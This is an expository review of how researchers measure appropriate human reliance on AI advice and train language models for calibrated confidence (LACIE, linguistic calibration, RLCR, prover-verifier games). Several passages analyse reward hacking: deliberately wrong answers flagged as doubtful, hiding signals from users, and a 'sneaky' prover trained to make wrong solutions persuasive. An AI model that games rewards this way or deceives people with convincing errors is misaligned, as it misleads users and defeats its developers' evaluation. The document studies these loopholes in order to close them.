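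$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{0.85 - 0.70}{1 - 0.70} = 0.50, \qquad \text{RSR} = \frac{0.50}{0.70} \approx 0.71.$$

These are the same values as before, and nobody had to answer twice. But they are averages, so they can't score a single response.

Schemmer and colleagues suggest modeling the missing initial answers from a set of questions that people have solved without AI. The model could estimate how likely a user was to have been right, though they note that this would still be an approximation. In a test of a related idea, *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) examined whether language models playing the part of users would rely on an AI's answers as often as people had in an earlier study. The best model's rates differed from the human rates by 22.5 percentage points. This is a reason for caution, but predicting someone's initial answer is a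 different task from predicting whether they will rely on an AI, and a model built on real people's answers might do better.

Even an accurate simulation would leave a developer unsure about individual cases. Suppose it shows that 70 per cent of people would get a certain question right unaided. The AI answers it correctly, and the user ends up with the right answer. If the user would have been wrong without the AI, the AI corrected a mistake and the case counts towards RAIR. If the user would have been right anyway, the AI only confirmed what they already thought, and the case should not count at all.

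## Judging reliance by what the person could have known

Recording the initial answer shows whether somebody changed their mind, but not whether doing so was sensible at the time. In the worked example, the person and the AI disagree on 20 type A questions, and the AI is right on 18 of them. Anyone who knew the AI's record on these questions would follow it all 20 times. Relative self-reliance and the simpler rates would count two of those choices as over-reliance, even though the person had no way to tell those two questions from the other 18.

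Type B has the same problem in reverse. The person is right in 12 of the 18 disagreements, so they should keep their own answer, but doing so would count as under-reliance in the other six. Someone who made the best possible use of the question type would finish with 86 right answers and eight recorded errors.

### Grading the outcome or the strategy

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call the usual approach outcome-graded reliance. One of their objections is that nobody can apply it until the result is known. Under this approach, a patient who chose the best doctor in the world but had an unlucky outcome chose wrongly. The approach can also give opposite results for the same decision. Suppose two loan applications are identical, the AI predicts that both borrowers will repay, and one defaults. Relying on the AI counts as right in one case and wrong in the other, even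 though the lender could not have told them apart.

Under the proposed standard of strategy-graded reliance, a person relies appropriately if they accept the AI's answer when they should expect the AI to do better than they would, and reject it otherwise. Suppose someone who is right 60 per cent of the time is unsure of an answer, and the AI is right 99.999 per cent of the time. They should follow the AI, and that decision is still appropriate on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong.

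What people should expect depends on what they know. Fok and Weld list several possibilities:

- Past accuracy alone. This sends every case to the same party, so the team can't beat its better member.
- The details of the case. Experienced photographers override a camera's automatic exposure in snow, where they know it goes wrong.
- The AI's answer. Someone who knows that an AI rarely raises false alarms can accept its alarms and check only its all-clears.
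- The AI's explanation. Fok and Weld think this rarely adds anything unless it lets the person verify the answer, as a route drawn through a maze does.

They support the last point with 29 results from earlier studies. Explanations allowed people to verify the answer in five, and all five showed complementary performance. Three others showed it too, but people in those studies did as well with only the AI's answer and confidence. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) disputes the conclusion, because an explanation can also help through its statistical connection with the right answer. In the worked example, the type of question helps in this way. It can't be used to verify an answer, but someone who uses it gets six more right answers than someone who always copies the AI.

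In another of Fok and Weld's examples, Avery and Blake sort images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right 10 per cent of the time. Both can always tell when it is right. With the AI, Avery's accuracy rises from 80 to 82 per cent and Blake's from 50 to 55 per cent. Both get nearly full marks under outcome grading, and they would under strategy grading too, because they follow the AI exactly when they should. The example is therefore an argument for measuring performance instead of reliance, and Fok and Weld do consider overall performance the better objective.

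Outcome grading remains the norm. All 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed judge reliance by whether the advice turned out to be right, and *From Process to Evidence* (2026) recommends the same standard for lawyers who use AI. This standard is easier to defend in law than in lending, because a lawyer can find a mistake by looking up a cited case before relying on it, while a lender has no way to look up whether a borrower will default.

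### A rational person's score

Guo and colleagues turned strategy grading into a measurement by adapting a method from *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023), which compared people reading charts with an imaginary rational reader. In the adapted version, a rational decision-maker sees the person's initial answer, the AI's answer and any other signals, meaning visible facts that bear on who is right. The decision-maker knows how often the person and the AI are each right given those signals, and must choose one of the two answers.

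The calculation has six steps. In the worked example, the type of question is the only signal apart from the two answers.

1. The reliance level, $\gamma$, is the share of disagreements in which the person follows the AI. The person does so in 16 of 38, or 42 per cent.
2. The rational baseline, $R_\varnothing$, is the best score from following the same party every time. Copying the AI gives 80.
3. The rational benchmark, $R$, is the best expected score from choosing case by case. Following the AI on type A and the person on type B gives 86. This means following the AI in 20 of 38 disagreements, so the appropriate reliance level is 53 per cent, and the person under-relies.
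4. The value of rational complementation, $\Delta = R - R_\varnothing$, is what the best use of both answers adds to the better party alone. Here it is 6.
5. The mis-reliant benchmark, $R^m$, is the best expected score at the person's own reliance level. The rational decision-maker ranks the disagreements by how much better the AI is expected to do, and follows it from the top of the list until they reach 16. All 16 are type A, so

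$$R^m = 56 + (16 \times 0.9) + (4 \times 0.1) + 12 = 82.8.$$

6. The person's actual score, $B$, is 78. The shortfall of 8 from the benchmark splits into two losses:

$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R^m}{\Delta} = \frac{3.2}{6} \approx 0.53, \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R^m - B}{\Delta} = \frac{4.8}{6} = 0.80.$$

The person therefore loses 3.2 right answers by following the AI too rarely and 4.8 by following it in the wrong cases. The second loss is roughly what one would expect if four of the 16 switches were on type B questions. The two losses add up to more than 1 because the person scores below the baseline.

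The table applies the same calculation to other ways of handling the disagreements, with losses in right answers.

| | Reliance level | Right answers | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep the initial answer | 0% | 70 | 16 | 0 |
| Always take the AI's answer | 100% | 80 | 6 | 0 |
| Toss a coin at each disagreement | 50% | 75 (on average) | 0.8 | 10.2 |
| Take the AI's answer on type B only | 47% | 64 | 1.6 | 20.4 |
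| The person in the example | 42% | 78 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| Take the AI's answer on type A only | 53% | 86 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who follows the AI only on type B relies on it almost the right amount but has the worst score in the table. A person who always copies the AI has no discrimination loss, but only because they never choose between cases. A low discrimination loss is therefore evidence of good judgement only if the reliance loss is also low.

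Guo and colleagues measure losses in payoffs because mistakes differ in size. In type A disagreements, the AI is right 90 per cent of the time and the person 10 per cent, so ignoring the AI loses 0.8 of a right answer on average. Following the AI in type B disagreements loses only a third of a right answer.

The consequences of each choice also affect which one is appropriate. If missing a tumour is ten times as bad as a false alarm, a person who sees a tumour should overrule an AI that says "no tumour", even if the AI is right nine times in ten.

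### The labelled cases behind the benchmark

To compute these scores, a researcher needs initial answers, payoffs, and enough labelled cases to estimate how likely each party is to be right given each combination of signals. These estimates replace case-by-case judgements about whether a mistake was avoidable, but they require more data than the worked example provides. On type B, the AI is right in six of 18 disagreements, which is consistent with a true share of about 16 to 56 per cent. From those cases alone, the researcher can't rule out that the person should follow the AI on type B as well.

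Narrowing the estimate to within ten percentage points would take about 85 type B disagreements, and therefore about 240 type B questions. Every additional signal divides the cases further. Ten yes/no signals produce 1,024 combinations, most of which would never occur in a typical experiment.

When the signals include a text or an image, every case may be unique, and there is no past record for that exact combination. Guo and colleagues then calculate two bounds on the benchmark:

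- For the upper bound, they treat the experiment's own data as the whole truth. If a case appears once and the AI was right, the rational decision-maker "knows" that the AI is right in such cases. This is overfitting, and the result is too high.
- For the lower bound, they use an algorithm called k-means to sort similar cases into groups, and let the decision-maker see only the group. Someone who saw every detail could always ignore the details within a group, so they could do at least this well. To avoid making the groups too small, the researchers form them on one part of the data and check the payoffs on the rest.

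The bounds can be far apart, as the worked example shows. The top row of the table puts all disagreements in one group, the middle row groups them by type of question, and the bottom row treats every question as unique.

| What the rational decision-maker can tell apart | Benchmark | Best score at the person's reliance level | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing within the disagreements | 80 | 74.2 | 5.8 | −3.8 |
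| The type of question | 86 | 82.8 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| Every question | 94 | 86 | 8 | 8 |

The upper bound of 94 is the score of someone who picks the right party every time, which is the standard used in outcome grading. A researcher who relies on this bound when every case is unique is therefore judging people by hindsight again. The negative loss in the top row comes instead from a cue that the calculation left out, which the person must have used to beat the calculated best score for their reliance level.

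A later paper by the same researchers, *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, replaces the groups with a model that learns to predict the right answer from the signals. This approach can handle text and images, but the benchmark then depends on how good the model is. The paper recommends testing the model on data it was not trained on and checking that its probabilities are accurate.

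### Three experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to data from three well-known experiments. They used the upper bound for the main results and repeated each analysis with grouped cases.

Lai and Tan (2019) asked people to spot fake hotel reviews with varying amounts of help from an AI. They concluded that people did better when the AI gave more information, and best when it gave both its answer and its overall accuracy. In the reanalysis, however, participants in almost every condition scored below the baseline, the accuracy of the AI alone. The benchmark was only slightly above that baseline, so even a rational decision-maker would have gained little from the participants' own answers. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to studying complementary performance. A small $\Delta$ also makes the two losses hard to interpret, because dividing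 by it turns a modest shortfall into a large number.

In this experiment, participants who saw the AI's accuracy had about the same reliance loss as those who saw a heatmap of influential words, but a smaller discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues suggest that the accuracy figure helped people recognise where the AI was better. It isn't obvious how, since the same figure applied to every review.

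Bansal and colleagues (2021) gave people multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, a law school admission test, and help from an AI about as accurate as they were. People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not improve their results. Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance, because explanations helped when the AI was right and did harm when it was wrong.

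The reanalysis confirms that people followed the AI more often than they should have, but this accounted for very little of their loss. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions, and people achieved only a small part of the improvement that was theoretically possible. If that is right, lowering people's general trust in the AI would have achieved little, and a useful explanation would have helped them see which answers were doubtful.

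Over-reliance can cause little loss because, on a question with four options, the person and the AI can disagree and both be wrong. It then makes no difference whom the person follows. The size of the discrimination loss is less certain because the upper bound counts errors that nobody could have spotted. But discrimination was still the main source of loss when Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with grouped cases.

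In the experiment by Fogliato and colleagues (2021), people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. Some saw the AI's estimate immediately, and others gave their own answer first. The original study found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. In the reanalysis, those who answered first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. This suggests that answering first helped people follow the AI about as often as they should, but didn't help them choose the right cases in which to follow it.

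That result is less secure than the one about the LSAT. In the appendix with grouped cases, Guo and colleagues write that seeing the AI's estimate immediately improved reliance loss, the opposite of the main result. People who saw the estimate immediately also never gave an answer of their own, so any figure for how often they switched to the AI's answer depends on an assumption about what their own answer would have been.

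Participants predicted re-arrest both as a yes or no and as a probability. With the AI's help, they improved on the unaided human score for probabilities but not for yes/no predictions. However, the framework fits probabilities less well, because a person who thinks 30 per cent and sees an AI estimate of 60 may settle on 45, which matches neither estimate. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their definition doesn't cover such compromises.

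### Who decides what the person could have known

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) endorses the framework's principle that any definition of appropriate reliance must account for the limited information available at the time of the decision. Someone still has to decide what that information was. In the reanalysis of Lai and Tan, Guo and colleagues added the text of the review to the signals because the two yes/no answers gave too few combinations for a meaningful benchmark. This was reasonable, but it held participants to a much higher standard.

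The standard becomes extreme when the question itself determines the answer. An LSAT question has one correct option, which a reader who understood the text perfectly would always find. If the text counts as a signal, a rational decision-maker with unlimited knowledge of how texts relate to answers would never follow the wrong party. Strategy grading and outcome grading then produce the same results. The difference matters most when chance affects the outcome, as with loans and re-arrests, or when the researcher deliberately limits the signals to what an ordinary person could use.

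The rational decision-maker also knows how reliable each party is, which people in experiments often don't. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers can blame a loss on human bias only if they gave participants the information a rational agent would need to find the best decision. They examined 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that claimed to find bias, and only 10 gave participants this information in at least one condition. The same caution applies to the two losses. If nobody told the person in the worked example that the AI was weaker on type B, their discrimination loss measures what they could gain from a better display and doesn't show that they reasoned badly.

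People may also know things that the researcher doesn't. A judge who has met a defendant, for example, might have noticed something that isn't in the file. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how this affects a benchmark. The researchers analysed data in which people answered exam questions alone, saw the answer of GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b, and then answered again. Where the person and the AI disagreed, the researchers simulated a rule that picked whichever answer was more likely to be right, based on the person's stated confidence and how often the AI got that question right.

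| | AI alone | People with the AI | Change under the simulated rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.4% | 85.1% | +2.6 points |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 78.7% | 79.5% | −1.4 points |

With GPT-4o, the rule followed the AI in about 92 per cent of disagreements, while participants followed it in 70 per cent. With Llama, the rule did worse than the participants it was meant to improve on, even though it used the AI's record on each question, which participants never saw. Kong and colleagues explain that participants could also read the AI's answer and judge its reasoning. The same thing happened in the worked example, where the discrimination loss was negative. A researcher who treated the simulated rule as the best possible performance would have concluded that these participants did better than the available information allowed.

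Even for GPT-4o, the rule reached only 87.7 per cent, slightly less than the AI alone. A benchmark estimated from limited data can fall below the baseline, although a true rational benchmark never can, because a rational decision-maker could always copy the AI.

Kong and colleagues also propose an explanation for the two losses. In their model, a person adds the AI's evidence to their own. Giving the AI's evidence the wrong weight corresponds to reliance loss. The person can also count some evidence twice by overlooking that the AI has the same evidence, for example because both learned the same textbook method. The researchers link this mistake, called correlation neglect, to discrimination loss.

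In this model, correcting a person's under-trust in the AI can worsen the effect of overlooking the evidence they share with it. If more than half of the AI's evidence is already theirs, and they overlook this and give the AI full weight, a weak AI makes them less accurate than they would be alone. Under-trusting it then protects them. The participants gave the AI only about 29 per cent of the ideal weight, but the estimated overlap was small, at 7 per cent for GPT-4o and 13 per cent for Llama, so under-trust gave them little protection.

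### What could serve as a reward

An AI trained to reduce the two losses could remove both without helping anyone. If it just repeated the person's initial answers, there would be no disagreements to score.

Hiding signals from the person would also work. Suppose the person could recognise type B questions only because the AI labelled them, and then it stopped labelling them. If the developer counts only the signals that the person can see, the benchmark falls from 86 to 80. Someone who copies every answer then meets the benchmark exactly and has no loss of either kind. To prevent this, the developer would have to fix the list of signals before training and not change it afterwards, whatever the model shows. Similarly, the rational decision-maker in Guo and colleagues' work sees all the features of the case, so the AI's explanations can't change the benchmark.

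Rewarding the AI for the person's payoff, here the number of final right answers, avoids both tricks. A developer could then use the two losses to help check whether the AI has learned to inform people or only to persuade them. If the person's score rises from 78 to 80 because they now accept everything, the reliance loss rises to 6 right answers and the discrimination loss falls to zero. If the score rises to 86 because they have learned to tell the types apart, both losses fall to zero.

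Strategy grading can also be adapted to score single responses: whenever the person follows the AI in a disagreement, the developer could reward the model with the AI's expected advantage, which is 0.8 on type A and −⅓ on type B. This requires the person's initial answer but no label for the case. The reward also varies less than one based on actual outcomes, because it does not penalize the model for the two type A questions on which following it was sensible but turned out to be wrong. But like the penalty for miscalibrated trust, this reward gives the model no incentive to help the person catch those two errors, and the developer has to update the estimates as training changes the AI.

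Another approach is to reward the AI for telling people things they don't already know. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities* measures this as the increase in the rational decision-maker's payoff when they see the AI's prediction as well as the person's decision. In the worked example, if the decision-maker also knows the type of question, the AI's answers raise the best possible score by 16, from 70 to 86. The person's answers add only 6 to the best score possible with the AI's answers. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) similarly argues that an assistant's value depends on what it adds to the person's own knowledge, which ordinary tests of AI models don't measure because they evaluate the model's output alone.

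The information paper tested the idea with 421 people who estimated house prices, first alone and then with one of two AI models. The models were almost equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3 and 14.5 per cent. One had more to add because it used two features that the researchers had disguised so that people couldn't interpret them. That model reduced people's errors by 6.2 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for the other.

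That difference is small, but it grew to 6.9 against 5.3 points when the display highlighted the features that carried information people lacked. A standard explanation of the better model's predictions (5.9 points) did no better than no explanation (6.0 points). The researchers built this advantage into the experiment, so the result shows that the method can work but not how often real models have something to add.

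This kind of reward is hard to earn by persuasion, because it doesn't depend on whether anyone believes the AI. For the same reason, it doesn't ensure that people benefit. The paper also reanalysed a study of 5,524 people who tried to spot deepfake videos. The AI's predictions contained about 65 per cent of the useful information available, and people's own judgements about 15 per cent. The judgements people made after seeing the predictions contained only about 30 per cent, so they failed to use more than half of the information in the predictions.

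## Models trained on a listener's decision to believe them

Because people can ignore useful information, as they did in the deepfake study, a developer might want a reward that depends on both whether an answer is right and whether people believe it. Collecting that many human judgements would be slow and expensive, so several research groups have used a simulated listener, a second model that accepts or rejects each answer in place of a person during training.

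### Right and accepted, or wrong and rejected

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, tried to make language models sound confident when they are right and doubtful when they are wrong. They prepared the training data in four steps:

1. Mistral-7B, a small open model, answered 10,000 questions from the trivia collection TriviaQA, ten times each, and expressed its confidence in words.
2. A program marked each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the accepted answers in TriviaQA.
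3. Mistral-7B also played the listener and gave a probability of accepting each response. The researchers told it to ignore its own knowledge and deleted the answer itself from the text, so it had to judge by how the response sounded. A probability above 0.66, the median, counted as acceptance.
4. The researchers ranked responses to the same question. Right answers that the listener accepted and wrong answers that it rejected tied for first place. Right answers that it rejected came next, and wrong answers that it accepted came last.

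This gave about 14,000 pairs, each with a better and a worse response. The researchers then used direct preference optimisation, which makes the better response in each pair more likely without fitting a separate reward model.

Training with the simulated listener raised Mistral-7B's discrimination from 0.54 to 0.74, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A version trained only to prefer right answers reached 0.58, so most of the gain came from taking the listener into account. Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters also improved.

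Five people recruited online then judged Mistral-7B's answers to 100 trivia questions. The researchers presented the answers as coming from a teammate in a game and left out cases where people already knew the answer.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31 of 37 (84%) | 10 of 42 (24%) |
| After training | 30 of 37 (81%) | 24 of 41 (59%) |

After the model was trained, people accepted 17 of its wrong answers, down from 32, and almost as many right ones as before. Their sensitivity to the difference between right and wrong answers, as signal detection theory defines it, rose from about 0.3 to 1.1, so the training had not just made them more suspicious of every answer.

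Training also made the model much more likely to say that it didn't know. On a separate test of 1,000 questions, the share it declined to answer rose from 0.8 to 25 per cent. If it declined at the same rate in the human test, about 20 of the 78 responses after training contained no answer. People would naturally have rejected these, so they may not have become much better at judging the answers the model did give. Declining was still useful, because the untrained model was much less accurate on the questions that the trained one declined.

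Some confident answers also became rude. When asked in which month Pearl Harbor was attacked, the trained model gave the correct answer with a stated confidence of 100 per cent and added "Duh". Stengel-Eskin and colleagues acknowledge that people might not want such a teammate.

### Paragraphs that help a reader forecast

A long answer may contain several claims that deserve different amounts of trust, so accepting or rejecting the whole answer is a crude response. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) instead had the listener state probabilities. They call a model linguistically calibrated if people who read its text can make calibrated forecasts about related questions. For example, a doctor might have to choose a treatment after reading a case note that gives one diagnosis a 60 per cent chance and mentions two others.

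The researchers trained Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, in two stages. They first turned TriviaQA questions into requests for a paragraph on the topic. The model wrote several paragraphs for each request, and a commercial language model combined them into one with a level of confidence for each claim. If nine paragraphs in ten named the same band, for instance, the combined version might give that band a 90 per cent chance of being correct. The researchers then trained Llama to write such paragraphs directly.

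In the second stage, a simulated reader read a new paragraph and the original trivia question, then assigned a probability to each possible answer. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader assigned to the right answer, which is about −0.1 for a probability of 90 per cent, −0.7 for 50 per cent and −4.6 for 1 per cent. Like the Brier score, this reward is a proper scoring rule.

The simulated reader consisted of two small models. One listed the possible answers mentioned in the paragraph, and the other gave each a probability. Both had learned to imitate the forecasts of a more general language model. The researchers then tested the results on people and asked them to set aside anything they already knew.

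| Training | Accuracy of people's top answer | Calibration error, people | Calibration error, simulated reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for right answers only | 59.6% | 0.404 | 0.367 |
| Imitation stage only | 57.4% | 0.163 | 0.166 |
| Imitation, then reward for the reader's forecast | 60.1% | 0.116 | 0.108 |

The first row is a weak baseline, because any sensible statement of uncertainty would have improved on it. Its calibration error of 0.404 is what readers would get if they were right 59.6 per cent of the time and always 100 per cent confident. The model in that row had learned to write plain paragraphs that expressed no doubt, so readers had little reason to report lower confidence.

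Most of the improvement also came from imitation, before any listener was involved. Imitation cut people's calibration error by 0.241, and the reward for the reader's forecast cut it by a further 0.047. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for the last two rows overlap slightly in the human test, but the much larger test with a simulated reader shows a clear difference. Rewarding the forecast probably helps, but a developer could get much of the benefit by teaching a model to report how consistent its answers are.

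The behavior partly carried over to other subjects. On biomedical questions, the simulated reader's calibration error was 0.342, compared with 0.620 for the model rewarded only for right answers. For biographies, a task neither model had trained on, the errors were 0.266 and 0.601.

### The always-wrong loophole

A model can be well calibrated without knowing much. Band and colleagues found that their small model was better calibrated than GPT-4 when they asked GPT-4 to state its uncertainty (0.108 against 0.212, where lower is better), although readers got only 65 per cent of questions right with the small model and 78 per cent with GPT-4. A reward that ignores the difference between calibration and knowledge can give a model a higher score for losing knowledge.

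*LACIE* ranks a wrong answer that the listener rejects as highly as a right answer that the listener accepts. In the worked example, the AI reaches one of these top outcomes 78 times in 100, with 68 right answers accepted and 10 wrong ones rejected. A model that answered every question wrongly and flagged each answer as wrong would reach a top outcome all 100 times, but it would be useless to anyone who wanted the answers.

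Among answers the listener rejects, the ranking places wrong ones above right ones. This gives the model an incentive to answer wrongly when its answer will sound doubtful.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues saw no sign of this. The model gave 37 right answers in the human test both before and after training, and its accuracy on the questions it answered stayed about the same. This is likely in part because the training pairs came from the original model's ordinary attempts to answer, and training lasted at most 250 steps. Reinforcement learning would give the model more chances to find the loophole, because the model would keep trying new responses.

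Yes/no questions are an exception, because a model that always gave the wrong answer and admitted it was wrong would reveal the right one. The loophole matters when ruling out one answer leaves many others possible, as with most trivia questions and most requests to a chatbot.

#### Why a Brier reward has the same problem

Suppose a model has a probability $p$ of being right and states $p$ honestly as its confidence. If the reward is the negative of the Brier score, the model loses $(1-p)^2$ when it is right and $p^2$ when it is wrong. Its expected reward is

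$$-\left[p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2\right] = -p(1-p).$$

This is zero, its highest possible value, when the model is certain to be right or certain to be wrong, and lowest when the model is right half the time. A model that can get only 60 per cent of a set of questions right would therefore gain by answering all of them wrongly with zero confidence.

Now add 1 to the reward whenever the answer is right. The expected reward becomes

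$$p - p(1-p) = p^2,$$

which rises all the way from 0 to 1. If the model states some other confidence $q$, its expected reward is $p^2 - (q-p)^2$, so it still does best to be honest.

If the extra reward for a right answer were only 0.5, the expected reward would be $p^2 - p/2$, which is negative when $p$ is between 0 and 0.5. A certainly wrong answer, with an expected reward of 0, would then score higher on average than one with a 40 per cent chance of being right. A bonus of 1 is the smallest that prevents this at every value of $p$.

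The logarithmic score does not combine with a correctness bonus so well. If the score applies to the model's confidence in its own answer, the expected reward with a bonus of 1 is

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

The table compares the three rewards for a model that states its confidence honestly.

| Chance of being right | Brier score only | Correctness and Brier score | Correctness and logarithmic score |
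|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 70% | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the last column, a model whose best answer has less than about a 65 per cent chance of being right would score higher by giving an answer certain to be wrong. Raising the correctness bonus to 5 would lower that threshold to about 2 per cent. No finite bonus would eliminate the incentive, because the logarithmic score's penalty for a confident mistake has no limit.

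Band and colleagues use a logarithmic score but avoid the loophole because they score the reader's forecast of the right answer, not a forecast of whether the AI's answer is right. If the model gave a wrong answer and said it was probably wrong, the reader would have no reason to assign the right answer a high probability, and the reward would be very low. The reward therefore encourages correct answers without a separate bonus.

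#### Closing the loophole for a listener who accepts or rejects

Giving a smaller reward for a rejected wrong answer than for an accepted right one would help, but it isn't enough on its own. Suppose the reward is 1 for an accepted right answer, 0 for a rejected right answer and 0.5 for a rejected wrong answer. If the model has a 20 per cent chance of being right and reports that probability accurately, the listener rejects the answer and the average reward is 0.4. A deliberately wrong answer that the listener rejects would get 0.5.

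The loophole closes if rejected answers score 0 whether they are right or wrong. The developer could set the reward at 1 for an accepted right answer, 0 for any rejected answer and $-c$ for an accepted wrong one, where $c$ is the harm of accepting a wrong answer relative to the benefit of accepting a right one. The model would still score higher by making people doubt its mistakes, because 0 is better than $-c$, but it could never raise its score by making more mistakes. With $c = 1$, the AI in the worked example would score 68 − 10 = 58, and a model that was always wrong and always disbelieved would score 0.

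### Rewards for correctness and calibration

Developers commonly train reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then gets the same reward as an answer the model knows, and the model isn't penalized for sounding certain when it is guessing. To address this, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model on the sum of correctness and the Brier score.

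Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), has the model state a confidence $q$ after its answer. If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = y - (q - y)^2.$$

A fully confident answer earns 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, while a wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. Damani and colleagues prove that the best strategy is to choose the answer most likely to be right and state its probability honestly. Earlier methods by Xu and colleagues (2024) and Stangel and colleagues (2025) rewarded calibration alone, and Damani and colleagues warn that larger models could exploit such rewards by giving wrong answers on purpose.

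In the worked example, an AI that honestly stated 96 per cent confidence on type A and 64 per cent on type B would earn 0.67 per question on average. If it instead answered every type B question wrongly and stated 0 per cent confidence in those answers, its Brier score would improve, but its average reward would fall to 0.46 because it would lose the credit for 32 right answers.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model, on 20,000 examples from HotpotQA and 15,000 mathematics problems. Each HotpotQA answer requires facts from two passages. The researchers removed one or both passages from two-thirds of the HotpotQA examples so that low confidence would sometimes be justified.

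| Training questions | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Mathematics | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Mathematics | Correctness and Brier score | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |

The models trained only on correctness expressed confidence that was unrelated to whether their answers were right. Adding the Brier score to the reward fixed much of this with almost no loss of accuracy. Accuracy could have fallen more, because the combined reward rises little when a model improves on questions it finds very hard. Raising its chance of being right from 0 to 10 per cent adds only 0.01 to the expected reward, while going from 90 to 100 per cent adds 0.19. A reward for correctness alone would add 0.10 in both cases.

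On six other sets of questions, the HotpotQA model had a calibration error of 0.21 when trained with the combined reward and 0.46 when trained on correctness alone. The error before this training was 0.40, so training on correctness alone made calibration worse. An error of 0.21 is still large, and Damani and colleagues note that the model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

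A developer could also leave the answering model unchanged and train a second model to predict when the first is right. On mathematics, this approach matched RLCR's calibration error and had better discrimination (0.78 against 0.67). RLCR did better on unfamiliar questions and does not require running two large models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents RLCR as a drop-in replacement for the usual correctness reward.

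RLCR has no listener and instead rewards the probability the model states, on the assumption that a calibrated probability will lead to calibrated trust. This is plausible, since people in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues closely followed a model's wording when judging its answers. However, Damani and colleagues measured the model's probabilities but not how much readers trusted the answers, and a user could misread or ignore a stated probability.

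### Solutions that people can check

When a model states how confident it is, people have to trust that the statement is accurate. If the model explains its reasoning clearly enough, they can check the reasoning instead. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models from the GPT-4 family to solve school mathematics problems in a way that people could check (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*).

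They first trained a model by rewarding it only for reaching the right answer. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. Wen and colleagues had found that models trained on correctness misled people less often than models trained on approval. The two results are compatible because a solution can be too confusing to check without being deceptively persuasive.

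The remedy was a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. Each round had two stages:

1. The verifier learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using an answer key.
2. The prover practised two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earned most for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earned most for incorrect solutions that convinced the verifier.

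The researchers then trained a new verifier on a mixture that included the prover's latest solutions. It had to learn to resist tricks that had fooled the previous one, which pushed the helpful prover toward solutions that were distinguishable from clever fakes.

Kirchner and colleagues collected 15,983 judgements from contractors to test whether the benefit extended to people. People judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly in later rounds. Each person saw a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions, so becoming more trusting would not have improved their accuracy. By the end, people could check the prover's solutions about as well as the original model's, and the prover solved more problems than the original model. But it was less accurate than the model trained only on correctness. The researchers call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax, and suggest that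 a developer might avoid it by having one model find the answer and another write the explanation.

The game does not reward a prover for always being wrong. In the version used for the human test, any solution that the verifier scored below average received −1, right or wrong, so the helpful prover gained nothing by making mistakes obvious. The same rule gave the prover no incentive to express doubt, so the method teaches a model to make its reasoning checkable but not to warn people when it is unsure.

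Training a sneaky prover is risky because it produces a model that is good at deceiving people. In a pilot study with ten people, the sneaky prover's mistakes became harder to spot in later rounds. The participants saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue or practice may have affected the result.

### Would people react as the simulated listener does?

These methods help only if the simulated listener responds to the same things people do. In the experiment by Band and colleagues, people and the simulated reader had similar calibration errors in all three conditions. But this was a favourable test, because many of the paragraphs stated percentages, which almost any reader would interpret the same way, and both kinds of reader were told to ignore what they already knew.

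The simulated listener matched people less closely in *LACIE*. Training reduced the share of right answers counted as accepted from 76 to 55 per cent with the simulated listener, but only from 84 to 81 per cent with people. Some of the simulated fall reflects questions the model declined to answer. Still, a developer who looked only at the simulation would have thought training made people much more likely to miss right answers.

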